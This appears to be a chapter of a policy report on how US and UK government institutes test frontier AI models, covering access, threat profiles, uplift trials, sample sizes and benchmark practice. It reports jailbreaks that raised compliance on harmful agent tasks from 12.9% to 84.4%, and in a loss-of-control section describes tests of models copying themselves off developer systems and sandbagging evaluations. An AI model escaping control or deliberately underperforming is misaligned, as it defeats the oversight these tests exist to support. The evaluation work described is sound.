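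The institutes asked the model questions, gave it tasks as an agent, had experts watch it work, and tried to break its safeguards. Before running the full set of tests, they ran them on practice tasks, read the results for signs that a faulty prompt or tool had held the model back, and fixed what they found. Each institute ran its own tests, and they gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

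For comparison, they also tested the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The main results for cyber and software skills were:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking challenges for technical non-experts | UK | 90% | 82% |
| 14 hacking challenges for apprentices | UK | 36% | 29% |
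| Improving other AI models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

In the hacking tests, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The upgraded model solved 13 challenges in the American test, one fewer than its best rival, and 5 in the British apprentice-level test, one more than its best rival. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

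In biology, the American team tested the model with multiple-choice questions about practical research. The model did worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory procedures and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it had software for analyzing them, so a test without that software would have underestimated what a user could do. The British institute didn't publish its biology results.

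Both teams got past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In a British test of harmful agent tasks, a simple attack raised the share the model complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%.

The institutes said in their report that the results should not be taken as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. The biology questions tested research skills and left out knowledge of weapons. The teams had tuned their agents mainly to Anthropic's models, which could put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. They also expected real users to find better techniques and stronger jailbreaks. The report gave no score at which either institute would have advised Anthropic to delay the release, and it came out four weeks after the model did.

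### How access fails

Lack of time was one of the main limits in 2024. The report mentions a "limited period" of access but doesn't give its length, which readers need to judge a negative result. Failing to find a dangerous ability in three days is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it than failing to find it in three months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says Executive Order 14409 later provided for up to 30 days of government access to certain models from participating developers.

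It can also be unclear which model the testers had. The Sonnet report says that they used a pre-deployment version and that an updated one might give different results, but elsewhere it identifies the tested model as the one available to Anthropic's customers. The two may well have been identical, but the report doesn't say so. In their next joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said only that they had tested "a version of" OpenAI's o1.

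The developer and the testers can reduce this doubt with little effort. The developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights it gave the testers and another of the weights it released. If the fingerprints match, so do the weights, although the testers have to trust the developer's calculation. The testers can also repeat part of the test on the public product. This is worth doing even when the weights match, because a new filter or different instructions can change the answers.

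Dependence on the developer's goodwill is harder to fix. A company can offer its safest model and hold back a riskier one, or stop cooperating after a harsh report. Testers who know this may soften their wording without being asked. There is no public evidence that the institute has done so, though most of its reports are private. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they chose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, given the government's 40 or more evaluations, but it is closer to the truth for claims the public can check.

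The institute could make this dependence more visible by publishing a short record, for every model, of what access it requested, what it received and for how many days. A refusal would then at least embarrass the company. Companies might object that the record would reveal their launch plans, but the institute could publish it after the release.

### The case for voluntary access

Companies have given the two institutes deep access without any legal order. Anthropic gave government testers prototypes of its defenses, details of how they worked and a list of known weaknesses, and the two sides were in touch daily at critical times. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to its ChatGPT Agent product. CAISI later found security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. If the testers could block a launch, a company's lawyers might insist on handing over only what the law required, and its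 engineers would hesitate to show testers an unfinished defense that didn't work.

This is a serious argument, but most of the evidence comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose, and mainly concerns safeguards and security, where the company and the testers want the same thing. OpenAI would want to know if criminals could take over its customers' accounts, but it would have less reason to welcome a finding that its new model was too dangerous to sell. The public record doesn't show how candid a developer would be when testing could lead to such a finding.

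Aviation suggests that mandatory checks don't have to stop people from volunteering information. An American manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner for passenger service until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. Pilots also voluntarily report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, and in return they get some protection from penalties. A law on AI could similarly require basic access to every frontier model and protect companies that volunteer more.

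## Choosing what to measure

A tester who has access to a model must decide what to look for. NIST has admitted that many evaluations of AI systems "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone show that the measurements are valid. For instance, a report that a model is "good at hacking" could mean that it can answer exam questions about hacking or that it can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers.

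### From a feared harm to a question

The institute gives its fullest advice on this step in NIST AI 800-1, a voluntary guide for developers. The guide's second draft is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025). A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could also help someone carry out a serious attack.

NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile names the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the developer has to predict its abilities from similar models already in use.

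An attack involves a chain of tasks, and a model may help with some and be useless for others. A model that writes excellent ransom notes adds little danger if criminals already write adequate ones. Testers should therefore look for the task that most attackers fail at today.

Suppose the testers worry that a small gang with no skilled hackers will use a model to extort money from a town's water company. The gang has to get into one office computer, reach the computers that hold the billing records, lock the records and collect a ransom. Investigators of similar cases tell the testers that amateurs often get into one computer but rarely get any further. A model could therefore do the most harm by helping the gang reach the billing computers, because other help with that step is scarce.

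The testers can now state the capability they fear as a specific task. An amateur using the model starts from an ordinary employee's account in a practice network built like a small utility's and tries to reach the billing records within two days. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the testers can count the successes.

What to measure also depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service already employs people who can get through such a network, but it may not have enough of them, so the testers might measure how many networks one expert can attack in a week with the model's help. NIST similarly warns in a footnote that criminals and states might use a single capability in different ways.

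### The comparison and the threshold

Some amateurs would reach the billing records without the new model, so the decision to release it should depend on the risk it adds, which NIST calls "marginal risk". NIST tells developers to measure this risk by comparing the model with the tools attackers already have, including existing models.

The result can depend heavily on the comparison. Suppose amateurs succeed 5% of the time with an ordinary web search, 10% with the best tools and free models already available, and 25% with the new model. The new model adds 15 percentage points to what attackers can already do, and AI and other new tools together add 20 points over a web search. A developer deciding whether to release the new model should care most about the 15 points, because withholding it would leave existing models and tools available, while the water company should care about the full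 25%.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large change. If the success rate starts at 10% and each of five releases raises it by 5 points, no single increase looks alarming, but the rate reaches 35%. Testers can guard against this by also comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on January 1, 2025.

They should also decide before the test which result would call for stronger safeguards. Otherwise a company eager to launch can call any result acceptable. They could choose the threshold by estimating the harm at different success rates. Suppose the police estimate that 200 such gangs each attempt one attack a year, and that a successful attack costs the victim $2 million. An increase in the success rate from 10% to 25% would raise the number of successful attacks from 20 to 50 a year and cost victims another $60 million. The testers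 might then agree that a rate of 25% calls for stronger safeguards.

This calculation assumes that the practice network is about as hard to get through as a real one, and that the number of gangs stays the same. The second assumption is doubtful, since easier crime tends to attract more criminals. NIST asks developers to consider how many malicious actors there are, what motivates them, what physical obstacles they face and how well society is prepared, and to say where their estimates are uncertain. The resulting figure will be rough, but others can challenge it if the testers write it down.

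### What the second draft changed

NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments, and NIST published a second draft in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft puts more emphasis on marginal risk. It adds an appendix on measuring misuse risk and long appendices on cyber risk and on chemical and biological risk. It also adapts the advice for developers of open models and includes new advice for others who handle models, such as cloud companies and app stores.

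The emphasis on marginal risk probably matters most for open-weight models. Their developers can argue that one more release changes little because people can already download something almost as capable. That argument is fair if the two models are close, which testers can measure. It is weaker if the new model is the first that amateurs can use successfully, since nobody can recall it once people have copied it.

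The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that belonged to the institute's consortium, called the new version "a marked improvement" on the first (CDT, 2025).

NIST lets each organization decide how much risk it will tolerate. Two developers could follow NIST's guide, AI 800-1, carefully, get the same result from the same test, and make opposite decisions about release. Anyone who checks a developer's work against the guide should therefore ask for the developer's risk threshold and when the developer set it, as well as the test score.

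### Automated tests, red teams and A/B tests

The institute's 2024 strategy named three ways of testing a model: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and A/B tests. Web companies use A/B tests to compare two versions of a page by showing each to randomly chosen visitors. AI testers can likewise randomly assign people to use a model or go without one, or to use one of two models.

| | Automated tests | Expert red-teaming | A/B tests with people |
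|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per run, once somebody has written the tasks | High, because specialists are scarce | Usually the highest, with dozens or hundreds of participants |
| Speed | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |
| Realism | Low for exam questions, higher for agents in a practice network | High, but for only a few attackers | High, if the participants and the task resemble the real ones |
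| What success can show | The model can do this task by itself | A skilled attacker can get this harmful result | The model makes this much difference to people like these |
| What it cannot show | How much the model would help a person | That an attack nobody found is impossible | What more determined people would manage |

NIST advises testers to start with cheap tests. If a model does badly on tests that are easier than the harmful task, that is some evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. If it does well or the result is unclear, testers move on to slower and more precise methods. A good score on a cheap test doesn't prove that the danger is real, because the model may fail under more realistic conditions.

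This logic depends on the substitute test being easier than the real task. In the water company example, an agent that can't get through a simple, undefended practice network will probably fail in a real one. But if the practice network has some odd feature that real networks lack, the agent may fail for that reason alone. NIST therefore says that a red team's substitute task should be at least as easy as the harmful one. It also advises giving a red team extra help, such as more access to the model, if its members have less time or money than the attackers they represent.

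The institute is still adding automated tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, its first benchmark made through a partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark should help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. An agency could run a benchmark like this on every new model and have its chemists examine only the few that score highly.

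A cheap test is more convincing if somebody has checked it against a more realistic one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such a check for tests in which a model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment. Another model scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that an essential part is missing. The testers then had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to see whether the scores were right.

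### How to design an uplift study

An uplift study is an A/B test of how much a model helps people. The institute can use these studies to find out whether a model helps criminals, and NIST also lists them among the center's methods for measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity.

NIST will take comments until February 22, 2027 on its draft guidance on such studies, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Whatever the final version recommends, anyone planning a study has to decide who takes part, what the control group gets, what counts as success, how long participants have, and who knows which group each participant is in.

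*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check those choices. (The lead author is Christopher Kelly, not the institute's first director.) It starts from four kinds of validity that social scientists use, which become four questions when applied to the water company study. Are there enough participants to tell a real difference from luck? Did the model cause the difference? Does reaching the records in a practice network measure the skill that the testers fear? Would the result hold for other people and other networks? The paper adds a fifth principle, that outsiders should be able to verify and repeat the work.

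The participants should resemble the attackers in the threat profile. Computer science students would be too skilled to stand in for the gang, and people who have never typed a command might not be skilled enough. No study will recruit actual extortionists, who may work harder than volunteers because they expect a large payment. Offering participants a bonus for success narrows the difference in effort.

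The study should assign participants at random to the model or the control group. If participants could choose, the keenest might all choose the model, and the effect of their enthusiasm would be mistaken for uplift. The control group should have whatever attackers have now. The international network of AI institutes, now named NAAIMES, calls this the "status quo" and gives the internet as an example (NAAIMES, 2026). But many search engines now put AI answers above their results, so a study that limits its control group to the internet has to block those answers and keep participants off their phones.

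The outcome should be something an observer can check. Asking people whether the model helped them is a poor substitute. In an earlier trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, but believed afterward that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025 and today's are far better, but people can presumably still misjudge how much time the tools save them.

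A two-hour study may be too short for an amateur to learn to use the model well. A two-month study better shows what a determined attacker could do, but the developer may have replaced the model twice by the time the researchers publish.

Complete blinding is usually impossible, because people notice whether they have a model to talk to. Those without one may feel unlucky and try less hard, which would exaggerate the uplift. Testers can reduce this problem by giving one group an old model and the other a new one, without telling either group which it has. They can almost always keep graders from knowing which group produced the work.

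Researchers also need a rule for people who drop out. If the weaker members of the control group leave in frustration, those who remain will make the group look more skilled than it was. Researchers usually count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to and count those who left as failures. This works well enough if both groups lose about the same number of people, but it exaggerates the uplift if many more people leave the control group out of boredom.

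### What recent trials found

Studies of written and computer-based work have found large effects. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25, and the model group's odds would have been about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54%.

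*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, while 47 people with a technical background did the programming tasks, typically one each. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so more practiced users might have gained even more. But because only ten people answered most of the written questions, one or two unusual participants could have shifted the result.

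A trial in a real laboratory found much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. If everyone had attended every session, they would have worked almost 24,000 hours, which is about $600,000 in wages at $25 an hour, excluding laboratory costs.

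The design dealt with several of the problems described above. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups, so the training could not create a difference between them. Participants worked only during study hours, on laptops the researchers supplied. They could read online forums but not post questions. The group with AI could use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

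Only 5.2% of the people with AI models completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without them. These percentages represent four and five people, far too few to show a difference in either direction. At growing cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but this difference just missed statistical significance.

This trial is too small for a company to cite as proof that models don't help amateurs with biological weapons. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 points in the control group's favor to 6 points in the AI group's favor. The result is therefore compatible with models having no effect or with their nearly doubling the completion rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and the ones on sale now are much more capable. It still shows that a model may help people write a good plan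 without helping them nearly as much to carry it out, which is a good reason to be careful with any biology test that assesses only written answers.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, for example, compares two models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure measures progress from one model to the next on a single task, not the total effect of AI on research.

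### How many people a study needs

The laboratory trial shows why researchers should calculate the number of participants in advance. In the water company example, the testers want to distinguish a success rate of 10% with existing tools from 25% with the new model. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. They also want 80% power, which means that if the true rates are 10% and 25%, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A standard formula gives the number of people in each group:

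n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the difference that the testers want to detect. They would need about 100 people in each group, or 200 altogether, plus some extra in case people drop out.

Detecting smaller differences requires far larger studies. To distinguish 10% from 17.5%, a gap half the original size, the testers would need about 330 people in each group. The same formula explains why the laboratory trial's result was weak. With about 76 people in each group and 6.6% of the control group finishing, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the models had raised the completion rate to about 22%, more than three times the control group's rate.

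The usual 80% power is also a questionable choice for safety work, since one study in five will miss a real effect of the size the testers fear. Researchers in many fields accept this because they worry more about announcing an effect that isn't there. A tester checking whether a model helps with extortion or weapons may reasonably worry more about missing a real effect. Raising the power to 95% would take about 160 people in each group, which costs more but is still manageable for a computer task.

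Few testers could afford such a study for every model and every threat. A sensible compromise is to run one large study, check which cheap tests predicted its result, and use those tests on the next few models. Testers would have to repeat the large study periodically, because a cheap test that predicted uplift well for one generation of models may not do so for another.

### Risks that are hard to demonstrate

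The water company attack is plainly one of the "demonstrable risks" in the institute's current mandate. Other risks are harder to demonstrate because the demonstration would itself be dangerous. NIST says in AI 800-1 that imitating an attacker realistically may be too dangerous or unethical, for example if it meant trying to make a volatile substance. Testers then have to use a harmless substitute, and a skeptic can still object that nobody has demonstrated the real risk.

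A strict reading would also leave out the risks of models that don't exist yet, although NIST asks developers to forecast those before training begins. It would leave out slow harms from many small effects too, such as a model that makes millions of people slightly worse at judging evidence. An experiment with 200 people might not detect an effect that small.

A small office can reasonably publish only what its tests have shown, but it has less reason to limit its investigations to demonstrable risks, because testers often can't know whether they can demonstrate a risk until they try.

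Loss of human control over an AI system is the hardest case. The 2023 executive order's definition of dual-use foundation models included models that could evade human control through deception. NIST quotes that definition in its guide AI 800-1, but the guide covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents.

Part of the method for misuse still works when the actor is the model itself. The harmful act might be the model copying itself to a computer that its developer doesn't control. Testers can break this into steps and measure each one, much as they would for the gang. The UK AI Security Institute does this with simplified tasks, and the success rate of the models it tested rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It also tests whether models can sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. By late 2025 it had seen models do this when told to, but had no evidence that they had tried it on their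 own.

These tests show what a model could do. The gang in the earlier example already wanted to commit a crime, but a model that is able to escape may never try. Testers therefore also need what NAAIMES calls propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It is very hard to rule out rare behavior with these evaluations. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a common statistical rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of runs). At that rate, an agent that people start a million times a day could misbehave up to 3,000 times a day. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

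The comparison and the threshold are also harder to choose. A control group without AI makes no sense when the AI is the actor, so testers have to compare one model with another. They also have no police estimate of how many attempts to expect each year and no long record of past incidents to help them estimate the cost.

Testers can measure one likely contributor, how much AI speeds up AI research, in nearly the same way as misuse. If research moves much faster, people have less time to notice and fix problems with each new model. METR's pilot is an early attempt to measure this speedup. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities involved are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Testers learn little about a model that can work usefully for weeks from a test that takes a person eight hours, and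 a test that takes a person several weeks costs far more to run.

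## Running automated tests of models and agents

CAISI published its draft advice on automated tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. In July it published an evaluation of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, with enough detail about the settings for a reader to follow the whole test.

CAISI's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to CAISI, it draws on the center's experience of testing frontier models with American companies. The international network of AI institutes gives more detail on several steps in its guide, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

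Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) assessed how the model compared with earlier frontier models from the United States and China. It finished the assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17.

### Choosing the benchmarks

CAISI measured GLM-5.2's abilities with nine benchmarks: two in hacking, two in software, two in science and three in mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes each one.

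ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The model can earn up to 16 "flags" for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code on the victim's machine.

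SWE-Bench Verified is a public benchmark of 489 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code to fix it. PortBench is CAISI's own private benchmark. The model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

Anyone can repeat a public test and compare the result with earlier results, but the tasks may have been in the model's training data. Private tasks are less likely to have been, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Using both lets testers check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public tasks than on the private ones.

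The choice of benchmark can also change the ranking. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On CTF-Archive, CAISI's public set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. A tester who ran only one of these benchmarks would have a misleading idea of how the two models compare at hacking. Testers should choose their benchmarks before they see any scores, or they may be tempted to drop one whose results they dislike.

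The network's guide recommends that testers read some of a benchmark's tasks before adopting it. Spending an afternoon on this can save weeks, because a benchmark's name doesn't reliably indicate what it contains.

### Hosting the model and checking the set-up

CAISI accessed the American models through interfaces provided by their developers or by cloud companies. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on rented servers, so it did not have to send its private tasks to Z.ai. The results might have been different on Z.ai's own service, especially for security and safeguards.

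A tester who hosts a model has to choose how precisely to store its parameters. Storing each in 8 bits instead of 16, a form of quantization, halves the memory they need but rounds the numbers, which can make the model slightly worse. CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including the maximum amount of reasoning before an answer.

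Mistakes at this stage are common and hard to notice. A model given a badly formatted prompt or run on a faulty server still answers, but less well, and a tester may attribute the low score to the model itself. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs many benchmarks, found that bugs and instability at the companies that host models were the largest source of errors in its evaluations.

CAISI looked for such mistakes by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics). Its results matched Z.ai's, which is good evidence that the model was running properly. The check can still miss a small loss of quality. GLM-5.2's score of 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond had a standard error of 2 points, so a real drop of 2 or 3 points could be mistaken for chance. The check is also weak evidence that an agent is working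 properly, because a model can answer science questions perfectly even if a broken command line makes it fail every hacking task. Testers can check the tools separately by giving the agent a few easy tasks that it should almost always solve.

Testers must also decide which safeguards to leave on. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards such as filters, but it did not remove any model's trained refusals. A refusal would have counted as a failure, so the scores may slightly understate what a model could do for someone who had removed its refusals.

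### The scaffold

For most agent tasks, CAISI used a simple scaffold called ReAct, which comes with Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. The model writes down its next step, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of budget. For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusted the scaffold to match the benchmark's official version.

Giving every model the same simple scaffold makes the comparison easier to understand, but it may be unfair to some models. A model trained to work with a particular set of tools may do worse with others. Epoch AI found that scaffolds have a huge effect on agent benchmarks, especially for weaker models.

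The right scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. A company deciding which model to buy should test each one in the scaffold its employees will use. A government that wants to know whether a model can hack into a power company should look for the scaffold in which the model performs best, since a serious attacker would do the same. It should treat a score from a basic scaffold as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

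### The token budget

An agent that doesn't stop on its own can run for weeks, so testers set a limit, usually in tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens for each task in PortBench and CTF-Archive, and 500,000 for each task in SWE-Bench Verified.

The weights are needed because an agent reads far more than it writes. At each step, the scaffold typically sends the model the whole record of the agent's work so far. If that record is 50,000 tokens long, ten more steps add at least 500,000 tokens of input, nearly all of which the model has already read. Rereading takes little computation because the computer can reuse most of the earlier calculation.

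CAISI therefore counts output at 100%, unique input (text the model reads for the first time) at 23%, and total input, including everything it rereads, at 2%. Suppose an agent has written 400,000 tokens and read 1 million tokens of new text, and its total input comes to 15 million:

| Type of token | Number | Weight | Counted toward the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 400,000 | 100% | 400,000 |
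| Unique input | 1,000,000 | 23% | 230,000 |
| Total input | 15,000,000 | 2% | 300,000 |
| Sum | | | 930,000 |

The agent has used 930,000 of its 1 million weighted tokens. The remaining 70,000 will not last long, because both reading and writing count toward the limit.

CAISI doesn't explain how it chose the weights, but they resemble AI companies' prices, which are usually several times higher for output than for input, with a large discount on input that the model has recently processed. One weighted token therefore costs about as much as one output token. At $25 per million output tokens, one attempt at all 489 problems in SWE-Bench Verified would cost at most about $6,100. Five attempts at each would cost about $30,000 per model, which is a noticeable expense for such a small office.

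ExploitBench had a different limit, 300 messages per task. A message limit favors a model that thinks at length in every message, while a token limit favors one that is brief. Either is acceptable, but readers need to know which one the testers used.

A larger budget can raise the score considerably. The British institute, AISI, found that raising the limits changed how capable agents appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and even how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. In separate work with the security company Irregular, it concluded that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in hacking. A failure at 1 million tokens therefore shows only that the model didn't do the task for about $25, at the price above, and an extortionist who expects a large ransom would spend more.

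Testers can inexpensively check whether a budget limit caused an agent's failures by rerunning 20 of the failed tasks with ten times the budget. If the agent still fails them all, the limit probably wasn't the main obstacle. If it solves eight, the published score mostly reflects how much the testers were willing to spend.

### Finding a good prompt

CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a short prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. Without this prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.

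This is a large effect for an instruction that contains no mathematics. Writing an explanation may have helped the model reason, or the grading program may have found clearly marked answers more easily. In the second case, the lower scores would have measured the model's formatting. On one of the tests GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so a 5–10% drop for GLM-5.2 would have made a small gap much larger. The assessment doesn't say whether CAISI gave the other models the same prompt.

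Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's ability. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. But a tester who tries many prompts and reports the best score will make the model look stronger than it is, because some prompts do well by luck. For example, a model might have a true score of 50% with each of 20 prompts. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 5 points in either direction. If the 20 results vary independently, the best of them will be about 59% on average.

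Testers should choose the prompt on some tasks and report the score on others. The network's guide calls breaking this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score, a set testers shouldn't look at until they have finished tuning.

Testers could split the 285 puzzles in CTF-Archive into 5 for first experiments, 210 for tuning and 70 for the final score. The final score would be less precise than one based on all 285 puzzles. For scores near 50%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 70 puzzles and 3 with 285. These proportions are only a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of tasks could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final score.

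The guide also advises doing small runs before paying for a full one. Testers should keep complete logs of what the model read, wrote and did, along with its version, its host and every setting. They can then read a sample of the failures and check whether the grader rejected any correct answers.

### Turning answers into a score

Grading is simple when a program can check the answer, such as a number or a piece of code. For open-ended answers, testers often use another model as the grader. The network's guide recommends having people grade a representative sample to see whether they agree with the model's grades.

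Some benchmarks give partial credit, which makes their scores easy to misread. PortBench measures the share of hidden tests that the rewritten tool passes, so GLM-5.2's score of 41.7% isn't the share of tools it rewrote successfully. ExploitBench has 41 flaws with 16 flags each, or 656 flags in total, and GLM-5.2's 21.4% is about 140 of them. It could have earned those by crashing V8 in many ways or by taking complete control in a few cases. The second is far more dangerous, but both could produce the same score. A tester worried about real attacks should also report how often the model reached the last flag.

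Repeated attempts raise a further problem. Consider an agent that has a 70% chance of success each time it tries a task, and give it five tries:

- Its average success rate is 70%.
- Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%.
- Its chance of succeeding every time is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 99.8% matters when an attacker can try five times, and the 17% matters to a bank that wants an agent to make payments.

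In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group of Princeton researchers argued that the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty, when repeated runs are essential for learning whether an agent is reliable. Two agents can both average a 70% success rate, but one may always fail the same 30% of tasks while the other fails unpredictably. An employer can avoid only the first agent's failures, by not assigning it those tasks.

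The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and newer models may not follow this pattern. The extra attempts are still worth running when an agent will work without supervision.

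### What GLM-5.2 scored

These are the results on the three benchmarks, in percent, with standard errors:

| Model | ExploitBench | PortBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |

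The standard error shows roughly how much a score would vary by chance if CAISI repeated the test with similar tasks. For GLM-5.2 on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard formula for one attempt at each problem gives:

√(0.753 × 0.247 ÷ 489) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points

This matches the published figure, which suggests that CAISI ran each problem once. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far on each side, from 71.4% to 79.2%, so readers should check which of the two a chart shows. The GLM-5.2 assessment uses standard errors for individual benchmarks, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of another Chinese model two weeks later, uses 95% intervals.

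GLM-5.2 was clearly behind all three American models on ExploitBench and PortBench. How it compares with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other Chinese model, is much less certain. GLM-5.2 scored 2 points lower on PortBench and 2 points higher on SWE-Bench Verified, both well within the margin of error. CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, but it based that ranking on many benchmarks combined, and these two alone would not support it.

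Z.ai ranked its model, GLM-5.2, between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software benchmark.

CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolds and token budgets. So if a company reports a score of 80% for a new model, comparing that score with this table doesn't show that the model beats GLM-5.2. Readers can compare models within the table because CAISI tested them in broadly the same way.

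CAISI's results for hacking agree well with separate British work. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The British institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.

### When a model has seen the test

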